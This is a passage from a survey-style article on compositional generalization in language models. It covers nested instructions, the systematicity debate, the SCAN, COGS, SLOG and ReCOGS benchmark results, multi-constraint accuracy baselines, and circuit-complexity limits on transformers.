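# Compositional generalization from simple to deeply nested instructions

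## Depth, length and novelty in composed instructions

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of parts and rules learned in other combinations. Someone who can follow "write the title in capitals" and "keep the summary under fifty words" can usually follow both at once, or follow either one within a larger, new request. Researchers have asked since the 1980s whether neural networks can do the same. The question now concerns large language models because they receive most of their instructions as ordinary text. A model may follow each of several rules and still fail when a user combines them in an unfamiliar way or nests them more deeply than its training examples did.

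Such a failure can occur because the instruction is deeply nested, is long, contains many requirements, or combines familiar pieces in a way that is new to the model. Nesting depth is the largest number of operations, clauses or scopes that lie one inside another. Length is the total number of operations, or of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), however they are arranged. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that models follow instructions less well when there are more of them, when the input is longer and when the answer is longer. An experiment that increases all of these together cannot show which one caused the failure.

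### Compositionality, systematicity and productivity

The principle of compositionality comes from the study of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) formulates it as the claim that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents together determine its meaning. For example, "big dogs and cats" has two meanings, although none of its words is ambiguous, because "big" can apply to the dogs alone or to both animals. The principle describes languages, however, and does not specify what a speaker or a machine must be able to do to count as compositional.

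In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were the wrong kind of theory of the mind. They observed that no native speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl without also knowing how to say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity and contrasted it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where a learner can memorize any entry without knowing the rest. If the mind assembles thoughts from reusable parts, systematicity follows, since both thoughts need the same parts. A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections, and it learns by adjusting the weights. This design doesn't require the network to build the two thoughts from the same parts, so it could have one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks might at best describe how a symbol-using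 mind is implemented.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument is still in dispute, partly because it concerns explanation as well as behavior. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with exactly four sentences. A mind could use all four correctly from a bare list, but the list would not explain why every such mind has all four and never just three. On this view, a network's good behavior does not answer the challenge. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, judge networks and people by the same behavioral standards. They find the remaining gap in compositionality smaller than ever, and note that people also depart from strict rules. An older objection, by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, applies to symbolic systems too. As *How Psychological Learning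 Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts it, a machine that manipulates the symbols "John", "Mary" and "loves" need not be able to represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that one can contrive a symbolic system with such gaps, but reply that creating them takes extra rules. People who give instructions to a model can leave much of this aside, since they need the behavior rather than an explanation of it.

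In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) tested systematicity and productivity in separate experiments. They defined systematicity as the ability to recombine known parts and rules in new ways, and productivity as the ability to handle inputs larger than any in training. Depth generalization, meaning success on structures nested more deeply than any in training, is one part of productivity. The researchers trained three networks on an artificial language of commands that edit strings of letters. To test systematicity, they kept four pairs of commands, such as "swap" directly before "repeat", out of the training data and then tested the networks on those pairs. To test productivity, they trained on sequences with at most eight commands and tested on sequences with nine or more. The best network got 72% right on the unfamiliar pairs and 50% on the longer sequences.

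People also have trouble with nested sentences, and depth alone does not explain it. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which most readers cannot untangle, although it has only two clauses inside the main one. "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" also nests one clause inside another, and a child can follow it. The first sentence is harder because the reader has to hold several unfinished clauses in mind at once.

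### Four things called "nested instructions"

Writers use the phrase "nested instructions" for at least four arrangements, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

The simplest form of nesting is a function applied to the result of another function, written f(g(x)). The inner function g has to run before f can. In the string-editing language of Hupkes and colleagues, "append swap F G H , repeat I J" contains three operations. Swapping the first and last letters of F G H gives H G F, repeating I J gives I J I J, and appending the second result to the first gives H G F I J I J. The depth is two, because "swap" and "repeat" are both inside "append" but not inside each other. The instruction "echo swap repeat I J" nests all three of its operations, so its depth is three. A mistake in an inner step usually makes the result of every step outside it wrong.

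Constraints on an output can also nest, when each applies only to a part of the response, called its scope. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a news brief in JSON, a text format in which labeled fields hold values. The response must be a JSON object with the fields "headline" and "bullets"; the headline must contain "report" and "policy" and have at most 60 characters; the bullets must form a list of three items; and each item may have at most 15 words. The word limit applies to items inside the list, which is itself inside the object. The writer has to keep track of where each rule applies, rather than work from the inside out as in a nested calculation.

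The form of nesting most familiar from contracts and company policies is a condition with exceptions, such as "do this unless A, except when B." The nesting is in the logic that decides whether to act. *ComplexBench*, a 2024 collection of 1,150 instructions, includes a related type. According to *When Thinking Fails* (2025), the collection combines constraints using four operations, called And, Chain, Selection and Nested, and Selection makes the required action depend on a condition.

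The remaining case is ranked instructions that conflict, which are not strictly nested. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns each instruction a privilege, or degree of authority, and counts the distinct privilege levels in a prompt as its tiers. If a developer's setting has privilege 82, the user's message 61 and a skill file 40, the developer's setting takes precedence in any conflict among them. It would still take precedence at 62, because only the order of the numbers matters. The model has to find which instructions conflict and pick the highest-ranked one in each group, without any instruction having to sit inside another, so having twelve tiers does not make a prompt twelve levels deep. The literature obscures this difference by using "hierarchy" for both ranks of authority and trees of scopes.

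### A refund rule with two readings

Consider an instruction that a shop might give to an automated assistant: "Refund the order unless it is older than 30 days, except when the item was faulty, provided the customer has a receipt." One way to read it is:

(not old) or (faulty and receipt)

The rule depends on whether the order is old, whether the item was faulty, and whether there is a receipt. It has three operators, "not", "or" and "and". Its depth is two because "not" and "and" are both nested inside "or" but not inside each other. On this reading, recent orders qualify automatically, and the receipt matters only for faulty items from old orders.

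The final clause can also govern the whole sentence:

((not old) or faulty) and receipt

Now every refund requires a receipt. The facts and operators are the same, but the depth has risen to three because "not" is inside "or", which is inside "and". Three yes-or-no facts allow eight cases.

| Older than 30 days | Faulty | Receipt | (not old) or (faulty and receipt) | ((not old) or faulty) and receipt |
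|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refund | no refund |
| no | no | yes | refund | refund |
| no | yes | no | refund | no refund |
| no | yes | yes | refund | refund |
| yes | no | no | no refund | no refund |
| yes | no | yes | no refund | no refund |
| yes | yes | no | no refund | no refund |
| yes | yes | yes | refund | refund |

The readings give different results only for recent orders without a receipt, faulty or not. A shop that tested the assistant only on old orders couldn't tell which reading the assistant was using. If the assistant refuses to refund a recent purchase without a receipt, that doesn't prove it misread the nesting, since it may have applied the deeper reading correctly. Anyone who scores a model on rules like this has to decide which structure is intended first.

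### Why depth, length and number usually rise together

Each new level of nesting needs at least one more operation, which usually adds words and facts. Another exception to the refund rule, say for gift cards, would add a clause, an operator and another fact to check. If every operator joins two parts and all branches go equally deep, a rule of depth d contains 2ᵈ − 1 operators and 2ᵈ facts. That means three operators and four facts at depth two, and 31 operators and 32 facts at depth five. A chain of single-argument operations grows much more slowly, with only five operations at depth five. Most material falls between these extremes.

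In the productivity experiment by Hupkes and colleagues, average depth rises from 3.9 in the training set to 8.2 in the test set, while average length rises from 16.3 to 32.9 tokens and the average number of functions from 4.3 to 11.5. The researchers divided the data by number of functions, so some test sequences have a depth of only four, well within the training range. A low score on this test is evidence of trouble with larger structures, but it cannot be attributed to depth alone.

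Deep instructions also tend to be novel to a model trained on ordinary text, because deep structures are rare in such text. Mao and Chen examined prompt templates from software projects and found 411 that specified a nested output format. Of these, 255 were nested one level deep, 131 were nested two levels deep, and only 25 were nested three or more levels deep.

Experiments can separate some of these factors. Hupkes and colleagues trained networks on two data sets of about the same size, only one of which included long sequences. The networks trained without long sequences scored lower on the test sequences at almost every depth and length. The difference must come from the training, since the test sequences were no harder, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from that of length. Separating those effects requires structures with the same number of parts in different arrangements,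 like the two readings of the refund rule.

### The independence baseline

More requirements give a model more chances to fail, even if depth has no effect. Suppose a model satisfies each constraint independently with probability p. The probability that it satisfies all n constraints is then pⁿ. If p is 95%, the model satisfies all the constraints about 60% of the time when there are ten and about 36% of the time when there are twenty. If p is 99%, it satisfies all ten about 90% of the time.

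Two common measures give very different impressions of the same responses. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints satisfied, pooled over all prompts. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of responses that satisfy every constraint in the prompt. If a model satisfies each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, its instruction-level accuracy is 95%, but its prompt-level accuracy on prompts with ten constraints is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). *SWE-IF* (2025) attributes the steep decline in its coding tests to this multiplication. *Instruction Capacity* reports that by 80 rules almost no answer is free of violations. This result doesn't require accuracy on individual rules to fall, because a model that stayed at 95% per rule would follow all 80 in less than 2% of its answers.

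Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested the independence assumption on 15 models, using prompts with one to twelve constraints. The average correlation between failures on two constraints was 0.067, where zero means no relation. But each added constraint cut p, the average success rate on single constraints, to about 92% of its previous value, so success on all constraints together falls faster than a fixed p would predict. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) lists success rates for instructions given alone, and raising those rates to the nth power would overestimate success on n instructions together if p falls in this way.

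Using pooled averages in the independence formula causes the opposite error, predicting too few complete successes. With eight constraints, Vasileva's models satisfied about 41% of individual constraints and all eight in 5.7% of responses, whereas 0.41⁸ is less than 0.1%. Averaging hides differences among models, and a few strong ones can supply most of the complete successes. Some models also tend to meet either nearly all the constraints in a prompt or almost none. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *ComplexIF* that most models keep about a third of their single-constraint pass rate when a task has three constraints. For a model that starts at 41%, that means roughly 14%, twice the 7% that independence predicts. This gap may be partly due to their keeping only tasks that a strong model had solved, which probably removes more of the hard cases as the number of constraints grows. The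 formula works best as a reference point for a single model at a fixed number of constraints.

Constraints in nested scopes are not independent. In Mao and Chen's checking procedure, a response that is not valid JSON also fails every constraint inside the JSON object. If an outer constraint holds in 95% of responses, and each of nine inner constraints independently holds in 95% of those, all ten hold in 60% of responses. The measured success rate of each inner constraint is only about 90%, because it includes the responses where the outer constraint failed. Someone who multiplied the ten measured rates would expect 38% and might wrongly conclude that the model is especially good at nesting. A fair test of depth compares nested and flat prompts with equal numbers of constraints and accounts for these dependencies.

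### How language models compute and learn

Any effect of depth beyond this must come from how a model computes or what it was trained on. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, using information from other positions in the text through a mechanism called attention. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a deeply nested instruction gets no more layers per token than a simple one.

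A language model first learns to predict the next token in very large amounts of text. Developers then train it further, and two methods matter most here. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. A developer might collect a thousand refund cases with the correct decision for each, then adjust the model's weights to make those decisions more likely. The examples determine what the model practices, including how deeply the rules are nested.

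In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the experiments relevant here, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct. The model can therefore learn methods that no example demonstrated, but it learns little from problems where all its attempts fail.

Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the refund rule, a model might write that the order is 40 days old, then that the item was faulty and the customer has a receipt, and only then approve the refund. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can work out an inner clause, write down the result and use it in the enclosing clause. The number of successive steps can then grow with the depth of the problem, but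 the text gets longer and an early mistake can carry through to the end.

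## Semantic parsing tests on sentences deeper than the training data

Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a logical form, a formal expression that states the sentence's meaning. It suits the study of nesting because researchers can generate thousands of sentences from a small grammar, choose how deeply the training sentences nest, and compute the correct answer for any deeper sentence. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, give "A cat smiled" this logical form:

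cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

The variables stand for things and events, and each is numbered by a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero. The first part means that x₁ is a cat. The second means that x₂ is a smiling event and x₁ is its agent, the one who smiles. A model's output counts as correct only if the whole expression is correct.

Nesting makes the logical form longer. "John saw the ball in the bottle in the box" has two nested prepositional phrases, so its logical form needs separate statements that the ball is in the bottle and that the bottle is in the box. Adding "on the floor" raises the depth to three and adds a statement that the box is on the floor, with a new variable, x₁₂. Deeper test sentences therefore also have longer outputs and higher variable numbers, and much of the dispute over COGS is about whether depth, output length or variable numbers cause the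 failures.

### SCAN and CFQ

In an earlier test, Lake and Baroni (2017) used commands instead of sentences. *Generalization without Systematicity* introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands paired with the actions that carry them out. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. They compared 180 designs of recurrent neural networks, which read a command one word at a time. Trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. One network reached about 93% accuracy after seeing only 4% of the commands.

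The same kinds of network did badly on a familiar verb in new combinations. Lake and Baroni trained them on "jump" only as a standalone command, but on "run", "walk" and "look" in every kind of command, and then tested them on commands such as "jump twice". The best network scored 1.2%, although a rule for "twice" that applied to any verb would have handled "jump twice" without further examples. When "turn left" replaced "jump", the best score was 90.3%. Many other commands, such as "walk left", already include a left turn among their actions, so the networks had seen that action in varied contexts. Adding eight combined "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy on the others to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

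Lake and Baroni also trained networks on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on the remaining 3,920, which need 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%. Its score rose to 60.2% when it was kept from stopping before it had produced the right number of actions, so stopping too early caused a large part of the difficulty. This experiment tests length and new combinations but not depth, because SCAN's grammar has no recursion and short commands already reach its nesting limit. For example, "jump opposite left twice and walk" takes only seven actions but nests as deeply as any command in the set.

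Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) pairs questions with database queries. As Kim and Linzen describe it, its harder tests keep individual parts about equally common in training and test data but change how often particular combinations occur. CFQ therefore tests unfamiliar combinations in general and does not measure depth separately. Researchers later applied least-to-most prompting, which has a model solve simpler versions of a problem first, to both SCAN and CFQ.

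### COGS

COGS has 24,155 training examples and 21 kinds of test case, with 1,000 examples of each. Eighteen of them test lexical generalization, the use of a known word in a known structure where it has not appeared before. For example, "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog." The other three test structural generalization, where the sentence structure is new. One moves a modifier from the object to the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned." The other two increase the nesting depth of prepositional phrases and of that-clauses, such as "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced." Training sentences have depths of 0 to 2, and the depth tests use depths of 3 to 12.

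Kim and Linzen trained a small transformer and two versions of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on this data alone. All three got 96–99% right on new sentences of the same kinds as the training sentences. Across the 21 generalization cases, the transformer averaged 35% and the LSTMs 32% and 16%. Nearly all of their correct answers were in the lexical cases, and their structural scores were at or near zero. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) describes a transformer whose overall score rose to 81% with longer training and a different way of encoding word positions, but it still scored zero on all three structural cases.

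The errors on deep sentences suggest that output length was part of the problem. The networks ended their output too early in 90.3% of these errors, whereas only 0.5% had the right structure with wrong variable numbers. The few successes all involved prepositional phrases at depth three, with outputs of at most 120 tokens, shorter than the longest training output of 153. Even at familiar depths, the transformer got only 13% right when the output exceeded 95 tokens. The LSTMs got 68% right on those long outputs, but the better of the two scored only 2% on deeper prepositional phrases. This drop suggests that depth had an effect separate from length, although many of the deep sentences also needed much longer outputs, up to 480 tokens.

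### SLOG

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger test with only structural cases. The training set of 32,755 examples combines the COGS training data with new sentences, including relative clauses and questions. The test set has 17 categories of unfamiliar structure with 1,000 items each, and six of the categories concern depth.

Two of those six use center embedding, in which one clause interrupts another, as in "Eva saw the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased." The same structure makes Fodor and Pylyshyn's sentence about the man, the boy and the girl so hard to read. Prepositional phrases and that-clauses in COGS are easier because each new phrase follows the previous one without interrupting it.

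SLOG's training sentences have depths of zero, one, two and four. Its test sentences have depth three, or depths from five to 12. Failures at depth three can't be explained by greater depth alone, because the training data already contains deeper examples of the same construction. At depth three, a transformer trained from scratch got 98.7% of prepositional phrases right, 55.2% of that-clauses and none of the center-embedded sentences. T5 and LLaMA, which were pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, got 64.1% and 50.7% of the center-embedded sentences right.

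For the deeper sentences, Li and colleagues separated outputs of up to 229 tokens, the longest in training, from longer ones. These are the scores for the shorter outputs:

| Construction, depth 5–12 | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 29.3% | 37.0% | 46.0% |
| That-clauses | 3.0% | 17.7% | 40.2% |
| Center embedding | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On outputs longer than any in training, all three models scored zero on every construction. Length alone was therefore enough to make them fail, but they also did badly when length was within the training range. This comparison does not fully rule out the effect of length, since an output can be under the training maximum and still be longer than most training examples. Li and colleagues accepted any consistent renaming of the variables, so models did not lose credit for numbering them differently.

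### Parsers with built-in composition rules

Li and colleagues also tested AM-Parser, which combines a neural network with a fixed set of hand-written rules. The network labels each word with a small piece of meaning, often with open slots, and predicts which words belong together. The piece for "chased" is a chasing event with one slot for the chaser and another for the target. The rules then join the pieces by filling a slot or attaching a modifier.

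Attaching "on the table" to "bottle" gives a piece of the same type as "bottle" alone, so "in" can combine with either. The same rule works at depth 3 or depth 12 without new training. The network still has to label and connect the words correctly, but these decisions concern single words and pairs of words, which differ much less between shallow and deep sentences than the full logical forms do. AM-Parser scored between 99.5% and 100% on all six depth categories.

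AM-Parser scored only 70.8% overall, because its rules also limit the analyses it can produce. It got every question like "What did Ava say that the cat saw?" wrong because the correct analysis needs crossing connections between words, which the version in this experiment could not represent. On some other questions, its accuracy ranged from zero to 80% depending on the random numbers at the start of training, since the network had to choose labels that were rare in the training data.

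Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, replaced the joining rules with a learned one. The network repeatedly updates its representation of each word using only that word and its immediate neighbors, applying the same update at every position. Repeating the update carries information through a long sentence without a separate rule for each depth. The system scored 100% on all six depth categories and 67.3% overall, but it still relied heavily on hand-written rules. A conventional parser with specified types of phrase produced the training targets, and another fixed procedure turned the final labels into logical forms. The network learned to reproduce the parser's output and did so correctly at depths missing from its training.

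Outside the depth categories, this system often got every example of a sentence pattern right or every example wrong. Wei attributes its failures on many questions to training data that contained no questions or relative clauses, but Li and colleagues put both into the training set, so that explanation cannot be right as stated.

*On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) describes a second system, which returned to fixed joining rules. Its labels also specify direction, so that a verb can take its subject from the left and its object from the right. The system scored 75.9% overall when it used the pretrained network BERT to read the sentence, 79.9% with ModernBERT and 90.7% with DeBERTa. The table below compares the systems by category and includes the weakest and strongest versions of Wei's system. The row for modifiers and gaps averages five categories in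 which a phrase appears in an unfamiliar position, and the row for questions averages six.

| SLOG category | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser | Learned joining rule | Directed labels, BERT | Directed labels, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, depth 3 | 93.1% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Prepositional phrases, depth 5–12 | 16.6% | 20.6% | 100% | 100% | 94.3% | 97.8% |
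| That-clauses, depth 3 | 60.9% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 18.8% | 81.9% |
| That-clauses, depth 5–12 | 5.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 100% | 17.7% | 64.8% |
| Center embedding, depth 3 | 64.1% | 50.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Center embedding, depth 5–12 | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 100% | 80.6% | 99.3% |
| Modifiers and gaps in new positions | 18.3% | 37.4% | 55.6% | 60.9% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| New kinds of question | 59.8% | 35.8% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 75.6% | 93.3% |
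| Overall | 40.6% | 40.1% | 70.8% | 67.3% | 75.9% | 90.7% |

The directed labels helped most with modifiers and gaps, where AM-Parser was weak. With BERT, the new system was worse than AM-Parser in every depth category, and its accuracy on deep that-clauses varied enormously between training runs. The joining rules work at any depth and produce the correct logical form from correct labels in more than 99.9% of cases, so the errors came from the network mislabeling words. This helps explain why replacing BERT with DeBERTa improved the depth scores so much.

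### The objection from ReCOGS

Wu and colleagues argue that COGS tests a particular notation as well as an understanding of sentences. Replacing x₃ with x₄₆ throughout a logical form doesn't change its meaning, but COGS scoring would count the result as wrong. Deep sentences make the notation harder to reproduce because they may need variable numbers that never appear in training, such as 48 when the highest in the training data is 47. A neural network represents each token as a list of numbers adjusted during training, so the list for a token absent from the training data is still random. Many transformers have the same problem with text positions beyond the end of the longest training sentence. A model could therefore have learned how that-clauses nest and still be unable to write the answer.

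To separate length from depth, Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end, renumbering the variables in the later examples and connecting the logical forms with "AND". A joined example might contain several short sentences about cats and dogs, so it trains the model on long outputs and high variable numbers without deeper nesting. They added between 256 and 3,072 of these examples. Scores on deep sentences rose well above the best earlier results they list, which were 25% for that-clauses and 35% for prepositional phrases.

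Wu and colleagues then built ReCOGS, a revised data set that includes joined examples and drops redundant symbols from the logical forms. In some training sentences, it moves a modified object to the front or inserts the filler word "um", so that modifiers occur at a wider range of positions. ReCOGS also assigns random variable numbers and accepts any equivalent numbering. A second version keeps the position-based numbers, and *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) reports scores for it. The table compares these with Wu and colleagues' scores on the original COGS. Both columns give average scores over 20 runs for small transformers trained from scratch.

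| Structural test | Original COGS | ReCOGS with position-based numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper that-clauses | 0.4% | 52.4% |
| Deeper prepositional phrases | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| Modifier moved from object to subject | 0% | 19.7% |

These scores show that a small transformer trained on shallow sentences can learn something it can use on deeper ones, contrary to the strongest reading of COGS. They don't show how much of the gain came from each change, and the more lenient scoring may account for some of it. Position-based names also helped the models in one respect. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with random numbers, accuracy fell, because the models had been using word positions to work out which number to write. The original difficulty came from numbers and positions beyond those in the training data.

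Even after the changes, the transformer failed on about half of the deeper that-clauses and most of the deeper prepositional phrases. The SLOG results are even harder to explain by length or names. One of SLOG's center-embedded examples at depth five has 24 words, and the training data has sentences of up to 28 tokens, so the example's positions and variable numbers fall within the training range. Yet T5 and LLaMA got none of the deep center-embedded sentences right, including those with outputs no longer than the training maximum. The transformer trained from scratch scored zero at depth three, which is also hard to attribute to length because its training included center-embedded sentences at depth four.

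*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn et al., 2022) found that sequence-to-sequence models, which read one string of tokens and write another, still scored near zero on the structural COGS cases when predicting a sentence's syntax instead of its meaning. This rules out awkward features of the logical forms as the cause of those failures, but not output length, because deeper sentences also need longer syntactic descriptions. Parsers with built-in rules of composition were nearly perfect on the same cases.

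COGS can also make nesting look easier than it is. Bruns wrote a program in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and it scored 100% on both ReCOGS depth tests, up to depth 12. The program compares the sentence with 19 flat patterns and handles extra phrases one at a time as it writes the output, without ever building a tree of nested phrases. This works because the phrases accumulate at the end of the sentence, so the program can finish with "in the bottle" before it turns to "on the table". The result shows that a transformer can represent a solution even if ordinary training doesn't find it. It also means that a high score on these two tests is weak evidence of a general ability to handle nesting, and that center embedding is the more demanding test.

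Bruns's program needs one special rule, to ignore nouns that follow a preposition when it looks for a verb's subject or object. Without this rule, a system may read "The cake on the table burned" as saying that the table burned. Bruns predicted that the small transformers would make this mistake. In one group of sentences where the transformers got only the agent wrong, they chose the noun nearest the verb in 740 of 765 cases. Li and colleagues noticed the same error in their tests. A preference for nearby nouns works well enough on short, familiar sentences, but it becomes unreliable when modifiers or clauses separate a verb from its subject.

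### More layers and more pretraining

An obvious way to help a transformer handle deep sentences is to add layers. But extra layers also add parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and larger networks tend to do better anyway. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) separated these effects by making the layers narrower as they added more. They compared models with different numbers of layers at three sizes: 41 million, 134 million and 374 million parameters. They trained each model first to predict ordinary text and then on COGS.

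Models with more layers did better on COGS, but the improvement leveled off at four to six layers at all three model sizes. Almost all of the gain came from the lexical cases, and even the largest models with many layers consistently failed on the structural ones. Petty and colleagues also checked whether models with more layers generalized better only because they predicted text better. They compared versions from earlier in training whose predictions were equally good, and the models with more layers still generalized better.

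The number of layers that helped depended on the kind of output. On a version of COGS without variables, performance leveled off at two to four layers even though the sentences had the same structures, so some of the useful extra layers may have helped with writing the notation. Bruns also saw no gain on the modifier test when increasing the small transformer from two layers to four. Layers may still matter for nesting, but adding them in these experiments did not lead the models to learn a general rule from shallow examples.

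Better pretraining has helped in some settings. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) further pretrained T5 to change the structure of sentences before training it on a variable-free version of SLOG. Two forms of this pretraining raised accuracy on center embedding at depth five or more by 8 and 14 percentage points. In Wei's system with directed labels, replacing BERT with DeBERTa raised average accuracy over the six depth categories from 68% to 90%. The joining rules stayed the same, so the gain had to come from more accurate labels.

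These benchmarks offer little direct evidence about current large language models. Wei's 2026 comparisons still use T5 and the original LLaMA to represent general language models. Newer models are also difficult to test in a controlled way, because researchers cannot easily ensure that the pretraining text excludes a given structure. Li and colleagues consider this problem less serious for very deep center embedding, because it hardly ever occurs in ordinary text.

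*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests comprehension with 9,720 questions about 360 center-embedded sentences, which have one to six embedded clauses. Half of the sentences describe plausible events, such as a dog chasing a cat. The others have the same structure but describe improbable events, such as a mailman seating a waiter, so a reader cannot guess who did what from general knowledge. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from about 80% with one embedded clause to between 24% and 52% with six.

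The accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences grew with depth. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered simple questions such as "What did the dog do?" without extended reasoning, its accuracy on plausible sentences was 99% with one embedded clause and 81% with six. On implausible sentites, it fell from 95% to 43%. General knowledge had apparently hidden much of the model's difficulty with structure on the plausible sentences. When the model could reason at length, it got 92% right on the implausible sentences with six clauses, but only about 60% on harder questions about chains of events.

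These sentences get longer as they get deeper, so the decline cannot be attributed to depth alone. Comparing plausible and implausible sentences at the same depth is more informative, because they have the same structure and differ mainly in how well the model can guess the answer from general knowledge. The large gain from extended reasoning suggests that the model had learned at least some of the structure but had trouble applying it in a single pass.

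### Human limits and fair tests

Sentences nested 12 levels deep are far outside ordinary language. Li and colleagues cite corpus research by the linguist Fred Karlsson, who found that nesting rarely exceeds five levels and that center embedding usually stops at two. People struggle with even two levels of center embedding, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's example shows. A model that fails on much deeper sentences may do no worse than most readers would.

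However, the original COGS models almost always failed at depths that people can understand. Kim and Linzen cite a 1974 experiment in which people understood three to five levels of that-clauses, as well as examples of similar depth in real text. At those depths, the COGS transformer scored 0% and the best LSTM 3%.

Linguists also distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of the rules, from performance, the use of that knowledge with limited memory and attention. On this account, English grammar allows any number of embedded clauses, but a reader can keep only a few unfinished ones in mind. According to *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), this explains why deeply nested sentences get gradually harder rather than becoming ungrammatical at a particular depth. It also explains why a linguistics student can diagram a sentence that is almost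 impossible to follow by ear. Li and colleagues defend tests up to depth 12 on these grounds, because they want to measure whether a model has learned the rule, not reproduce the limits of human memory. For someone who needs a model to apply a policy correctly, performance at three or four levels will usually matter more than whether the model has learned a rule that works at 12.

A test can also be unfair because the training examples support more than one rule. Wu and colleagues point out that if phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear in training only as objects, the examples could reasonably support a rule that subjects cannot have such modifiers, since real languages often treat subjects and objects differently. Similarly, the COGS training data never goes beyond two levels of nesting, so it could support a rule that two is the limit. SLOG largely avoids this problem at depth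 three because its training data includes depth four. A rule that allows four levels but not three would be very strange, so a failure at depth three is harder to defend as a sensible inference.

Direct comparisons of people and models are less conclusive. Madhusudan and colleagues gave eight of their sentences to 24 volunteers, with three people reading each sentence and answering six questions about it. On plausible sentences with one to four embedded clauses, people scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested on 30 plausible sentences at each level, averaged 58% with four embedded clauses, or 86% with extended reasoning. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that people may change strategy as sentences become harder. But each human score comes from 18 answers about one sentence, so the low score at three clauses may be due more to that particular sentence than to its depth.

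## What theory says about transformers and nesting

Trained networks often fail on deeply nested sentences, but these failures don't show whether a transformer could ever succeed. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, partly answers this question. It establishes limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass through its layers, and it identifies some cases where nesting requires less computation than it appears to.

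### Successive steps in a formula

An outer operation cannot start until the inner results exist, so nesting forces some work to happen in order. Consider a rule with eight yes-or-no facts, a to h, and seven operators. The operators can form a chain:

((((((a and b) or c) and d) or e) and f) or g) and h

They can also form a balanced tree:

((a and b) or (c and d)) and ((e and f) or (g and h))

Suppose that b is false and the other facts are true. In the balanced tree, the four inner "and" operations can happen at the same time, giving false, true, true and true. The two "or" operations then both give true, and so does the final "and". Each level halves the number of values, so the depth is log₂ 8, or three. The chain has the same number of facts and operators, but its depth is seven, so working from the inside out takes seven steps. With 1,024 facts, the depths would be 10 for the tree and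 1,023 for the chain.

However, the chain has a shortcut. The operation "and h" makes the result false if h is false and otherwise changes nothing, while "or g" makes the result true if g is true and otherwise changes nothing. A reader can therefore start from the outside. Here h is true, so "and h" changes nothing, and g is true, so the result is true whatever the inner part contains. The outermost operator that fixes the value determines the answer, and finding it does not require seven successive calculations. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for formulas that branch at every level. The depth of a written rule is therefore an imperfect guide to how many steps must be done one after another.

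### The limit on a single pass

Complexity theorists often model parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) defines the two classes of problem that matter here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. Each gate may take any number of inputs, and some gates take a majority vote.
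- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Each gate takes only a small, fixed number of inputs.

In both cases, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length, for example as its square or cube. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, but this has not been proved.

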